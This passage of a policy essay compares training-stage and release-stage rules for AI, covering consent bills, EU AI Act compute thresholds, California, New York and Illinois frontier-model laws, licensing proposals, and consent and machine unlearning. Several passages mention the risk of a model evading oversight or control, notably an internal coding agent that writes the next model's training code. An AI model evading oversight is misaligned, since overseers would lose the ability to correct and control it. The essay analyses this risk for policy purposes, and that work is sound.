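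It is difficult to decide which models count as statistics. An arrears scorecard based on thousands of tenancies plainly could, but a language model that can recite a tenant's letter does more than record general patterns. Japan's regulator would face the same dispute over memorisation that divides the EDPB from the Hamburg authority. It would face it earlier, because the answer would determine whether the developer could receive the files at all.

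### An American bill that starts from consent

In July 2025 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that takes the opposite approach. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted works without "express, prior consent". The bill would cover both training a generative AI system on the material and generating content that imitates or substantially derives from it.

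Like Article 88bis, the bill covers training and use in a single provision, but it would make both unlawful without the person's consent. A company could not hide the request in a privacy policy, or make its service conditional on consent to the use of more data than the service needed. Successful plaintiffs could recover at least $1,000 each, plus punitive damages, and contracts could not force people who sue into private arbitration.

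The bill would give Americans a claim that the privacy suits against OpenAI and Google lacked. A developer that scraped details about a million people could owe them a billion dollars even if none of them had a measurable loss. Federal courts might still reject many of their claims because they had no concrete injury, as the Supreme Court did in *TransUnion*.

A strict consent rule would also restrict careful developers, not only careless scrapers. A developer cannot ask everyone mentioned in a newspaper archive for consent, so it would have to remove their details, buy narrower datasets or risk lawsuits. The rule would protect a woman whose blog post about her divorce ended up in a training set, but it would also prevent a medical researcher from building a generative model with old records of patients who can no longer be traced. Article 88bis would apply a balancing test to both cases.

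The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not seem to have received a vote there. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

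## Safety rules for frontier models: a check before training or before release

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the consent bill to protect people whose data are used in training, also sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 to protect people from harm that models could cause. It would bar companies from releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, unless the companies took part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. If such a model helped a terrorist make a nerve agent, the victims would have a grievance against its developer even if none of their data had been used in training.

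Lawmakers therefore face the same choice in safety law as in data law, between checking a model before training and checking it before use, but for a different reason. Training matters in data law because companies use people's records for it, and in safety law because it produces a possibly dangerous model, which someone may steal, misuse inside the company or lose control of before it has any customers. The two kinds of law also tend to cover different models. The housing association's arrears model uses a lot of personal data but could not help anyone build a weapon, while a model trained only on computer-generated chemistry problems might help someone build one without using any personal data.

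### What the EU's AI Act requires during training

The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts an AI system on the market or into use. Article 2(8) exempts earlier research, testing and development, except testing in real-world conditions, though the GDPR still applies. The developer of a recruitment tool, for example, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data, by the time it sells the tool or starts using it. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 amendments postponed these requirements by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and by 12 months for products that EU safety law already covers, but rolled back nothing that already applied. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose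 models.

Duties begin earlier for the largest general-purpose models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to identify these models. A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

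A developer can estimate this number in advance. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (the model's internal numbers) and each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of text before it starts, so it knows that it will cross the threshold. It then has to go through these steps:

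1. It estimates the compute before the main training run.
2. It notifies the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method.
3. If it thinks that its model is less capable than the number suggests, it can say so and support the argument with forecasts of test results. It cannot argue that planned safeguards make the model harmless.
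4. The European Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The developer's duties continue in the meantime.

None of these steps requires the developer to wait for an answer before it starts training. The notice is more like a registration than an application, and the developer does not have to state in it whose data it will use.

The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run, so the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers training as well as release. The developer must also protect the model against theft, document how it trained and tested the model, and keep that documentation current. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* reports that the developer must publish a summary of the training content when it releases the model, and that the Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025.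 SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but that companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The closest thing in EU law to a safety check before training is in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they themselves determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

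These duties fall on "providers", and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. The Act's definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that plans a European release can expect to answer later for what it did during training, but it is much less clear whether the AI Office could act during the training run, or against a company that never releases anything.

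### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American company with offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company does not sell the model, but 400 of its engineers, 50 of them in Dublin, use it as a coding agent to write software, including the training code for the next model.

Companies use models internally before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic gave its staff successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training the model. He also cites an early 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

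Pistillo finds several ways the AI Act might cover the coding agent, though the question remains open. The Act applies to a company that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union", which could describe what the company does for its Dublin engineers. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to those outside the EU if the system's output is used there. If the Act covers the agent, it probably covers the model inside it too, because recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

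Two exceptions might apply, however. Recital 97 also exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Whether these exceptions apply would depend on what the engineers do with the agent. They should not apply if it keeps the company's online service running or ranks job applicants, but they might if it only runs experiments.

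Using a model to write the next model's training code is the hardest case. The company would call this research, but it is also how the company makes its next product, so it would be hard to show that the use is "solely" for research. This use worries safety researchers most, because people may become less able to understand and control models that other models helped to build, yet it is also where the Act's coverage is most doubtful.

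The law is clearer in California and New York. The company would have to assess the risk of catastrophe from using the model internally, including the risk that the model evades oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months. It would not have to publish a report on the model, because both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party.

These duties depend on the company's revenue. If it and its affiliates had earned $400 million last year, it would fall below the $500 million threshold and owe no summaries. It would still have to avoid misleading statements about risk, but it could use the same model in the same way without telling either state anything until it had a serious incident to report.

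### California, New York and Illinois

California's law was the model for New York's and Illinois's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect in stages in 2027 and 2028.

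All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using and deploying a model, but some of these stages carry more duties than others.

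| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run; no filing | Same, and a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file | Same filing duty, from January 2027 |
| Internal use | Large developers send risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the Emergency Management Agency |
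| Release | Public report before or at release | Same | Same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from January 2028 |
| State approval | None | None | None |

Large developers in all three states must also publish a safety framework, though Illinois does not require one until 2028. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. None of the three states requires such a review of the decision to start training.

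The filing required in New York and Illinois looks most like a permission to train. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and neither statute lets the state refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company concerned. New York's office can adopt rules that require more information in the filing.

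The Illinois audit goes further than anything in the other two states because an independent auditor can see the unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, but cannot block a model's release, even if they think the model is too dangerous.

Stricter versions of these laws failed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required safety testing and "kill switches". Before training a model, a developer would have needed security protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.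 The governor negotiated changes, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended Act contains no such ban.

### Proposals for a licence before training

Proposals to license AI became prominent in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested licences as a stronger option for the most dangerous models. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. Altman had changed his position by 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

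*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building an approval regime gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment for each run, with evidence about expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. Eventually, particular runs might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments already do. A run would not go ahead unless the company could show that the risks were low enough. The EU's notification requirement is already a modest version of the first step.

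The other work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), argues that the United States could constitutionally license AI much as it regulates aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. It would have developers make the case that a model is safe to release "before development even commences". They would have to rely heavily on forecasts. Developers can estimate test scores from smaller runs, but they cannot test safeguards on a model that does not exist yet.

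Drug and nuclear regulation suggest a better arrangement. An American drug company needs clearance to test a new drug on people and separate approval to sell it. Nuclear operators traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Since 1989 they have been able to apply for both at once, but they must still show that the finished plant meets the agreed criteria before loading fuel. For AI, the first approval could cover security and the testing plan, and the second could cover what the finished model can do.

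The United States has moved toward a more voluntary approach. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a federal executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold.

### Would a check before release come too late?

The main argument for a licence before training is that a check before release misses some of the worst dangers. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it can release it without the developer's permission. The state laws address this only in part. They require a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased models, but unauthorised access to a model is a reportable incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most dangerous model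 and nobody had yet been hurt, the company might have nothing to report.

Internal use is a weaker reason for a licence before training, because a regulator could instead require a check after training and before staff use the model. That check would have covered the coding agent. It would not cover a model that misbehaved during training or testing, and developers now often use early versions before training ends, so a regulator would at least need to require checks during training.

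An early decision is also easier to enforce because the company has less to lose before training starts. By the end of training, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and a regulator who refused release would have to justify destroying the value of that investment. European data regulators face the same pressure when they consider erasing an unlawfully trained model.

Critics' first objection is to using computing power as the trigger. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its guidelines describe a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations, which passes the computing-power test for a general-purpose model but isn't one. The test can also miss capable models, which is the more dangerous error. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they can make a finished model more capable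 by giving it tools or more time to answer, neither of which adds to the training count. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as a first filter because regulators can measure it early and it excludes almost every developer, but they would not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. Their position seems right for a notification, where a mistake means that a company files an unnecessary form. A licence needs better evidence, because a mistake could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

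Thresholds also become outdated. According to Crowell & Moring, a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A licence requirement fixed at that level would soon cover developers well behind the frontier. The European Commission can reduce this problem in the EU because it can adjust the threshold there without a new law.

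Requiring a safety case before training would add little to the work and expense of a company that already plans a run for months and spends heavily on chips, but a start-up might have to hire specialists before it had a product. Established companies could welcome a rule that kept start-ups out of the market. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing model development would concentrate power in a few hands and that governments should regulate uses instead. California's legislature tried to spare small companies, but it also said in SB 53 that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need more laws.

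Training licences are also hard to enforce, because a state or country can license only training within its jurisdiction, and a developer refused in one place might rent computers in another. A rule on release is easier to apply to foreign companies because they need access to the market, and the AI Act relies on this. Training licences would work best if the few countries with enough advanced chips agreed to require them, or if companies that rent out computing power had to check that their customers held a licence.

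### One licence for both data and safety

A single licence covering both risks to the people whose data is used and dangers from the model has some appeal, because both are hardest to deal with after training. Much of the paperwork would also overlap, since an applicant would describe its data sources, filters and security for either purpose. A regulator could add safety questions to the form for a South Korean project approval or a European health data permit.

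However, catastrophic risk and the use of old records need different triggers. Norway's sick-leave model, Iruda and the arrears model would all fall far below 10^25 operations, so a licence based on computing power would miss nearly every case in which old records were the problem. A licence required for any training on personal data would cover thousands of small models that pose no risk of catastrophe. No single compute threshold can address both concerns, because the compute formula includes the number of tokens but not whose words they are.

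Each regulator would also lack something that the other has. The AI Office and the American state agencies have no mandate to decide whether former patients could have expected a new use of their records. The AI Office could not take over that decision anyway, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee compliance with data protection rules, and the office is part of the European Commission. A data protection authority has that independence, but it usually lacks the staff, computers and access to secret information needed to test whether a model can help build a weapon. Its powers also depend on personal data, so it could do little about a dangerous model that contained none.

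Their aims can also conflict. A data regulator may want a developer to delete its training set as soon as the model is finished. A safety investigator who discovers six months later that the model can design a toxin may need the same files to find out how it learned to. If one body held both powers, it would make this trade-off internally, and outsiders might never learn about it. Two regulators would have to settle the disagreement between them, which is slower but easier for outsiders to see.

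Developers currently send the European Commission a notice with a compute figure before or during training, but the public learns about the data only from the summary at release, when objections can no longer affect that training run. A more modest step would be to add the main data sources to the notice and send it to the data protection authorities as well. They could then ask about the legal basis while the developer could still change the training set, as the Irish regulator could with Meta. This would make such early questions routine for the largest models, but it would not help the housing association's tenants.

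## What consent can and cannot authorise

Former tenants would learn nothing from a notice about computing power, and a safety licence would not involve consulting them. The housing association could ask them for permission. Regulators have mostly treated consent as impractical for training because developers cannot reach everyone whose data they use. Even when a developer can reach people and they agree, it is not obvious how much they have authorised.

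### Four conditions and a model without a fixed use

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has similar conditions but relies more on consent, because it has no legitimate interests basis. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Act requires a company to get fresh consent before training on data it collected for another purpose, unless the use is on the Act's list of exceptions. The Act does not cover data that people have made public themselves, so it would not require a scraper to get an Indian blogger's consent.

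Suppose a company that runs a dictation app asks its users whether it may train a general-purpose model on their recordings. The company plans to license the model to other companies and does not know what they will build with it.

The company can tell users which recordings it will use for training, who will handle them, and how likely the model is to repeat fragments, but it cannot tell them about the later uses. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of someone who agrees to voice sampling for one application and cannot foresee everything a synthetic version of their voice might later say. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) adds that even developers often do not fully understand what training on user data means for privacy. Users can therefore give informed consent to training and its known risks, but not to whatever the model later does.

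Medical research allows people to consent before the specific uses of their data are known. The 500,000 volunteers of UK Biobank agreed to health research in general, without knowing which studies would follow, and the GDPR's preamble accepts consent to "certain areas of scientific research". This works because health research has recognisable limits and somebody reviews each application for the data. A general-purpose model has neither safeguard. Broad consent is under strain even within research. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes general models of brain activity that developers train on decades of public datasets. The volunteers gave their data under different protocols, and the terms they agreed to may have little to do with the eventual applications.

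Consent is specific only if it names its purpose, and the company should ask for consent to training separately from consent to transcription. The wording "to train a language model that we will license to other companies" might be specific enough. "To improve our services" is too vague, and a similar clause was not enough for Scatter Lab in South Korea.

Whether users are free to refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing. If the app works equally well for those who say no, their choice is free. The housing association would find it harder to get freely given consent from its current tenants, since someone who is behind with the rent may not want to disappoint the landlord.

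Consent also covers only the person who gives it. One participant in a recorded meeting cannot consent for the others, and the same was true of the KakaoTalk chats.

### When a million people withdraw

The last condition, that people can change their minds, is the hardest to meet once a model has been trained. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful. But if the model still contains the person's data, the developer needs another legal basis to keep processing it, and must normally erase data that it held only by consent.

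Say a developer spends $100 million training a model on data about 50 million people, all of whom agreed. Over the next year, one million of them (2%) withdraw their consent. The developer can easily delete their files from the stored dataset if it recorded whose they were. Changing the model is much harder, and the developer has three options.

A developer can retrain the model without the people who left. This is the most reliable way to remove their influence, and costs about $98 million, or $98 per person. But people leave at different times. Retraining every month would cost nearly $1.2 billion a year. Retraining once at the end of the year would cost $98 million, but people would wait six months on average. A developer that replaces its model every year anyway can exclude them from the next one at almost no extra cost. The main expense is then retiring the old model, on which customers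 may have built their products.

Some researchers suggest training separate parts of a model on separate groups of people, so that the developer has to retrain only the parts affected by a withdrawal. This greatly reduces retraining when one person leaves. But if there are 10,000 groups of 5,000 people and 2% of people withdraw, each group loses about 100 people and the developer has to retrain every part.

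The second option, machine unlearning, adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the data. One common method runs training in reverse on those texts, making the model less likely to produce them, while training it normally on other texts to preserve its abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining, but recent evidence on how well it works is discouraging.

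The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) explains that tests can overstate forgetting because they usually ask straightforward questions, and a model that passes may still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that supposedly forgotten information can be recovered from the scores a model gives to possible next words, without retraining the model or looking inside it. The paper also cites earlier work in which storing a model's numbers less precisely restored erased information. Companies routinely do this to run models more cheaply, so a developer could undo its own unlearning by accident.

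Tests of unlearning are also small. In TOFU, a widely used one, models learn facts about 200 invented authors and then have to forget up to 20 of them. Our developer has to remove a million real people, many of whom also appear in the data of people who stayed. Even if unlearning worked for 99% of them, it would fail for 10,000, and the developer would not know which ones. The surest check is to compare the result with a model retrained without their data, but unlearning was meant to avoid the expense of retraining.

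The third option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes this kind of erasure, in which people can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. They must provide detailed reasons, links to the chats where the information appeared and proof of identity, and OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. If a review took 15 minutes, a million requests would keep about 150 people busy for a year. Automatic filters are faster but can affect the wrong people, because many people share a name. In late 2024 ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged it by mistake.

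Filtering quickly protects people from the most likely harm. But OpenAI can weigh requests because it relies on legitimate interests. A developer that relied on consent would have much less room to refuse someone who withdrew consent.

*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* calls withdrawal after training "pointless and ineffective". This is nearly right for the existing model but too strong overall, since the developer can filter that model and leave the person's data out of the next one. An honest consent form would give a date after which people can no longer withdraw their data, and say when the developer expects to retire the model.

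### Why the people in the data might need their own permission

One of the main arguments for checking training separately is that it is hard to undo. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) argues that the best time for the law to intervene is often when a company scrapes the data, because the many later uses are harder to control.

Another argument is that training itself harms people who may never use the product. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts an argument by Khan and Hanna that people lose something when a company takes their information out of its original setting and gives them no practical way to refuse. The harm is partly the unwanted observation and partly the risk that someone will use the information against them. On this view, a person has a complaint as soon as the dataset exists, even if the developer never releases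 a model.

The most developed theory behind this comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that every setting has norms about which information people may gather there and where it may go, and that breaking these norms violates privacy. The theory grew out of the problem of surveillance in public places, where the older idea of privacy as secrecy gives little help. Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five features. For a woman who writes about her rare illness on an open patients' forum, they would be:

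- the subject, who is the woman herself;
- the sender, also the woman;
- the recipients, who are other patients;
- the type of information, such as symptoms and medication;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which she shares it, here the expectation that members help each other.

If a company scrapes the forum to train a chatbot, the information is still about the woman and her symptoms, but the other features change. The company becomes the sender and the recipient, and if the model memorises the post, anyone who asks the right question becomes a recipient too. The company also takes the information without helping anyone on the forum in return. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applies the theory and concludes that training a model for public use on people's text violates their expectations if they did not intend the text for such a wide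 audience.

The fact that the forum was open to anyone does not settle whether its users consented to training. Solove and Hartzog compare it to a restaurant, where diners overhear each other's gossip and forget it, but would behave differently if they knew someone was recording every table. People also publish things by mistake, without meaning to offer them as training data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a finding by Truffle Security that a Common Crawl archive from December 2024 contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys.

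Contextual integrity can also justify a new use. The woman might welcome a model that helps doctors recognise her illness sooner and object to one that sets insurance premiums, though both would be trained on the same post. The theory supports judging training separately from deployment, but whoever judges it has to know what the model is for.

Solove and Hartzog do not think consent is the answer, because websites could easily make users click a button that allows scraping and then sell the data in deals where users have no say. They call consent in most privacy laws "fictional". They would allow mass scraping of personal data only when it is necessary to further the public interest, and would add protections against harm and against a gradual change of purpose. A company could still profit, but it would have to show benefits to others. This is close to the South Korean approval system and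 the European health data permit, which both leave an official with the hard task of deciding what counts as a public benefit.

### Why others would regulate the use instead

President Obama's council of science advisers recommended in 2014 that policy should focus more on how organisations use big data and less on how they collect and analyse it. The reasoning applies well to AI, because including a file in a training set does not by itself cause anyone to be refused a flat. Rules about use also protect applicants whose data was never in the training set, as the case for a direct ban on inferring depression in hiring showed.

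This argument is strong for models that make predictions but weaker for models that memorise their training data. Someone rejected by a landlord at least knows that a decision has been made and can challenge it. A woman whose post has been memorised by a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot know who is using it or what it outputs. Rules about use rely on someone noticing the harm, and she may be the last to notice. These rules also come too late if somebody steals the training files before the model is used.

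A further objection is that nobody can judge whether training is justified without knowing the use. The patients' forum supports this, and CNIL and the American appeals court in the Westlaw case both judged development partly by its intended product. But the objection applies only to assessing training in isolation. A regulator can set conditions on use when it approves training, as the European health data permits will, and for a general-purpose model it can at least ask about capabilities and access.

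Solove and Hartzog share the scraping industry's worry that a ban on scraping would favour large platforms, which have their own users' data. Many American privacy laws let companies use data in almost any way they announce, and several companies have already rewritten their terms to mention AI. A strict consent rule for scraping would also favour large platforms, because they can ask their users with a pop-up while a start-up has no contact with those users. Legislators could reduce this advantage by applying the same rule to platforms' own data, although platforms would still find it easier to ask for consent.

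Consent can also distort the data, which is why Foresight's developers wanted the whole population. Suppose 500,000 of the 50 million people in the earlier example, or 1%, speak a minority language. If a tenth of them opt out, compared with 2% of everyone, their share of the data falls only to about 0.9%. If the developer has to ask first, and 3% of them agree compared with 10% of everyone, their share falls to 0.3%. The worry about bias is therefore mainly an argument against requiring people to opt in, and a much weaker one against letting them opt out.

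### Permission from someone other than the individual

Where individuals cannot give valid consent, somebody else might decide on their behalf, most obviously a legislature. The Norwegian regulator recommended that route to NAV. A statute can cover people whom nobody can trace, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. But a majority can vote away the privacy of a minority, such as people with a particular illness. The Danish student aid order also shows how little a statute may settle.

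A data trust would work on a smaller scale. Members would authorise trustees to negotiate with developers for them, and the trustees would have a duty to act in the members' interests. They could hire an expert to examine a developer's safeguards, which no single user would do. In the EU, any member could still overrule the trustees, because the preamble to the Data Governance Act of 2022 states that people cannot waive their GDPR rights. A trust also represents only those who join, and the former wife in the divorce posts is unlikely to belong to the same trust as her ex-husband.

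*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which a group hears evidence and decides together. In its invented example, a national data protection authority convenes an assembly on using images from websites to train generative AI, partly because users often post photos of people who never agreed to it. The company explains its data practices and intended uses, and members can ask what the model could produce. The authority holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people because of how AI systems affect their communities.

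The separate assembly solves the problem that a random sample can miss a small minority. If 2% of the population strongly objects to a plan, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen people will include none of them. The assembly's legal effect is less clear, because under the GDPR a hundred people cannot consent for 50 million. Its members could still tell a regulator what people reasonably expect, which is a central part of the legitimate interests test. When three judges in Cologne applied that test, they decided what Facebook users had expected in 2024 without consulting any users.

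Collective bargaining has a better record, but it depends on having a union, known employers and work to withhold. Most people in training data, such as those whose posts a company has scraped, have none of these. The Writers Guild of America had all three when it struck for 148 days in 2023, and its new contract limited how film studios could use AI in writing. On training, the contract only recorded that the guild kept the right to argue that using members' scripts was forbidden.

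Paying people for their data is simpler than getting their consent. But if a developer shared the $60 million that Google reportedly pays Reddit each year among 50 million people, each would get $1.20. That might be fair payment for a restaurant review, but it would hardly make up for exposing a medical diagnosis. Payment also gives the poorest people the strongest reason to sell their data. It can reward people who agree, but it doesn't mean that people who would refuse at any price have consented.

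### What people say they accept

Surveys rarely ask about training as such, and their wording matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research institutes, surveyed 3,513 UK residents for a March 2025 report and found that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI. People who are concerned may still consent, and they may have been reacting to the companies more than to the training. In the same year noyb, which was campaigning against Meta's AI plans, commissioned a poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. It found that 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI, but many people will tolerate something they do not positively want.

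*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* (Christakis, 2026) describes the evidence on chatbots more generally as thin and cites three surveys. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. A British study found that 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

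Contextual integrity explains these findings better than the idea that people say one thing and do another. Someone can willingly describe symptoms to get an answer and still object if the company keeps them for another purpose. The British figure is the most awkward for developers, because people who do not understand the risks cannot give informed consent to them. None of these surveys shows how many people would accept training with particular safeguards, which a regulator would most like to know.

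### What frontier developers disclose and offer

The largest developers have data about most people who have ever been online. King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. Business customers' data were typically excluded by default, while ordinary users had to opt out, if they could. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default.

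Anthropic was the last of the six to change. It had previously trained on chats only if users had switched the setting on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using its chatbot, Claude. If they allowed it, Anthropic would keep new chats for five years instead of 30 days. Forcing a choice is better than hiding a setting, but much depends on how the choice is presented. The CJEU held in 2019 that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent, so in Europe a setting that is on by default needs another legal basis.

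The opt-outs also have gaps:

- Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that opting out does not affect models it has already trained or training it has already started. It may still use chats that its safety systems flag to improve its safety models.
- OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that an opt-out covers new conversations. If the user then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Christakis found that at least two providers do this without warning the user.
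- Google's users generally lose their saved chats if they turn off the setting that allows wider reuse, according to Christakis. That makes refusal costly for anyone who wants to return to a conversation.

People who appear in scraped data have less control than users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says website owners can block the company's crawler through robots.txt, but this does not help people who are only mentioned on a site. They can object through a privacy portal if they can identify what to object to. Anthropic says in its guidance on training data that it does not link such data to individuals and so has limited ability to find one person's information. Both companies ask for examples of the model's answers. In practice, people can complain about a model's answers but can hardly find out whether their information was in the training data.

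A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. It says the data may include personal information and dates the first use of the datasets to 2021, a year after OpenAI released GPT-3. It names no dataset, so a reader could not tell from it whether their blog was included.

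An opt-out may not make this training legitimate, because a low opt-out rate could mean either that people are content or that they missed the notice. Suppose 2% of the 50 million people object. If only 30% noticed the announcement, the million objectors came from 15 million people, or one in fifteen of those who knew. The other 35 million didn't object because they hadn't heard about the training, so the developer couldn't claim that 98% approve.

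An opt-out can help protect a developer's own users if they can use it before training, lose no features by doing so and cannot undo it with an accidental click. Even then, it is a safeguard that supports another legal basis, not a form of consent. It cannot protect people whose data appears in scraped pages or other users' chats, because most of them will never learn that there was anything to refuse. Permission to train on their data has to come from a law or a regulator that has considered their interests.

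Christakis would go further than better settings, with a "Sealed Mode" for health and mental health conversations. The provider would not use these chats for advertising or, apart from narrow safety exceptions, for training. This would match what people seem to expect when they confide in a chatbot, and they would not have to find the right setting while worried about a lump or a panic attack. But the user still has to choose the sealed mode. If a woman mentions her husband's depression in an ordinary chat about holiday plans, the protection does not apply to him.
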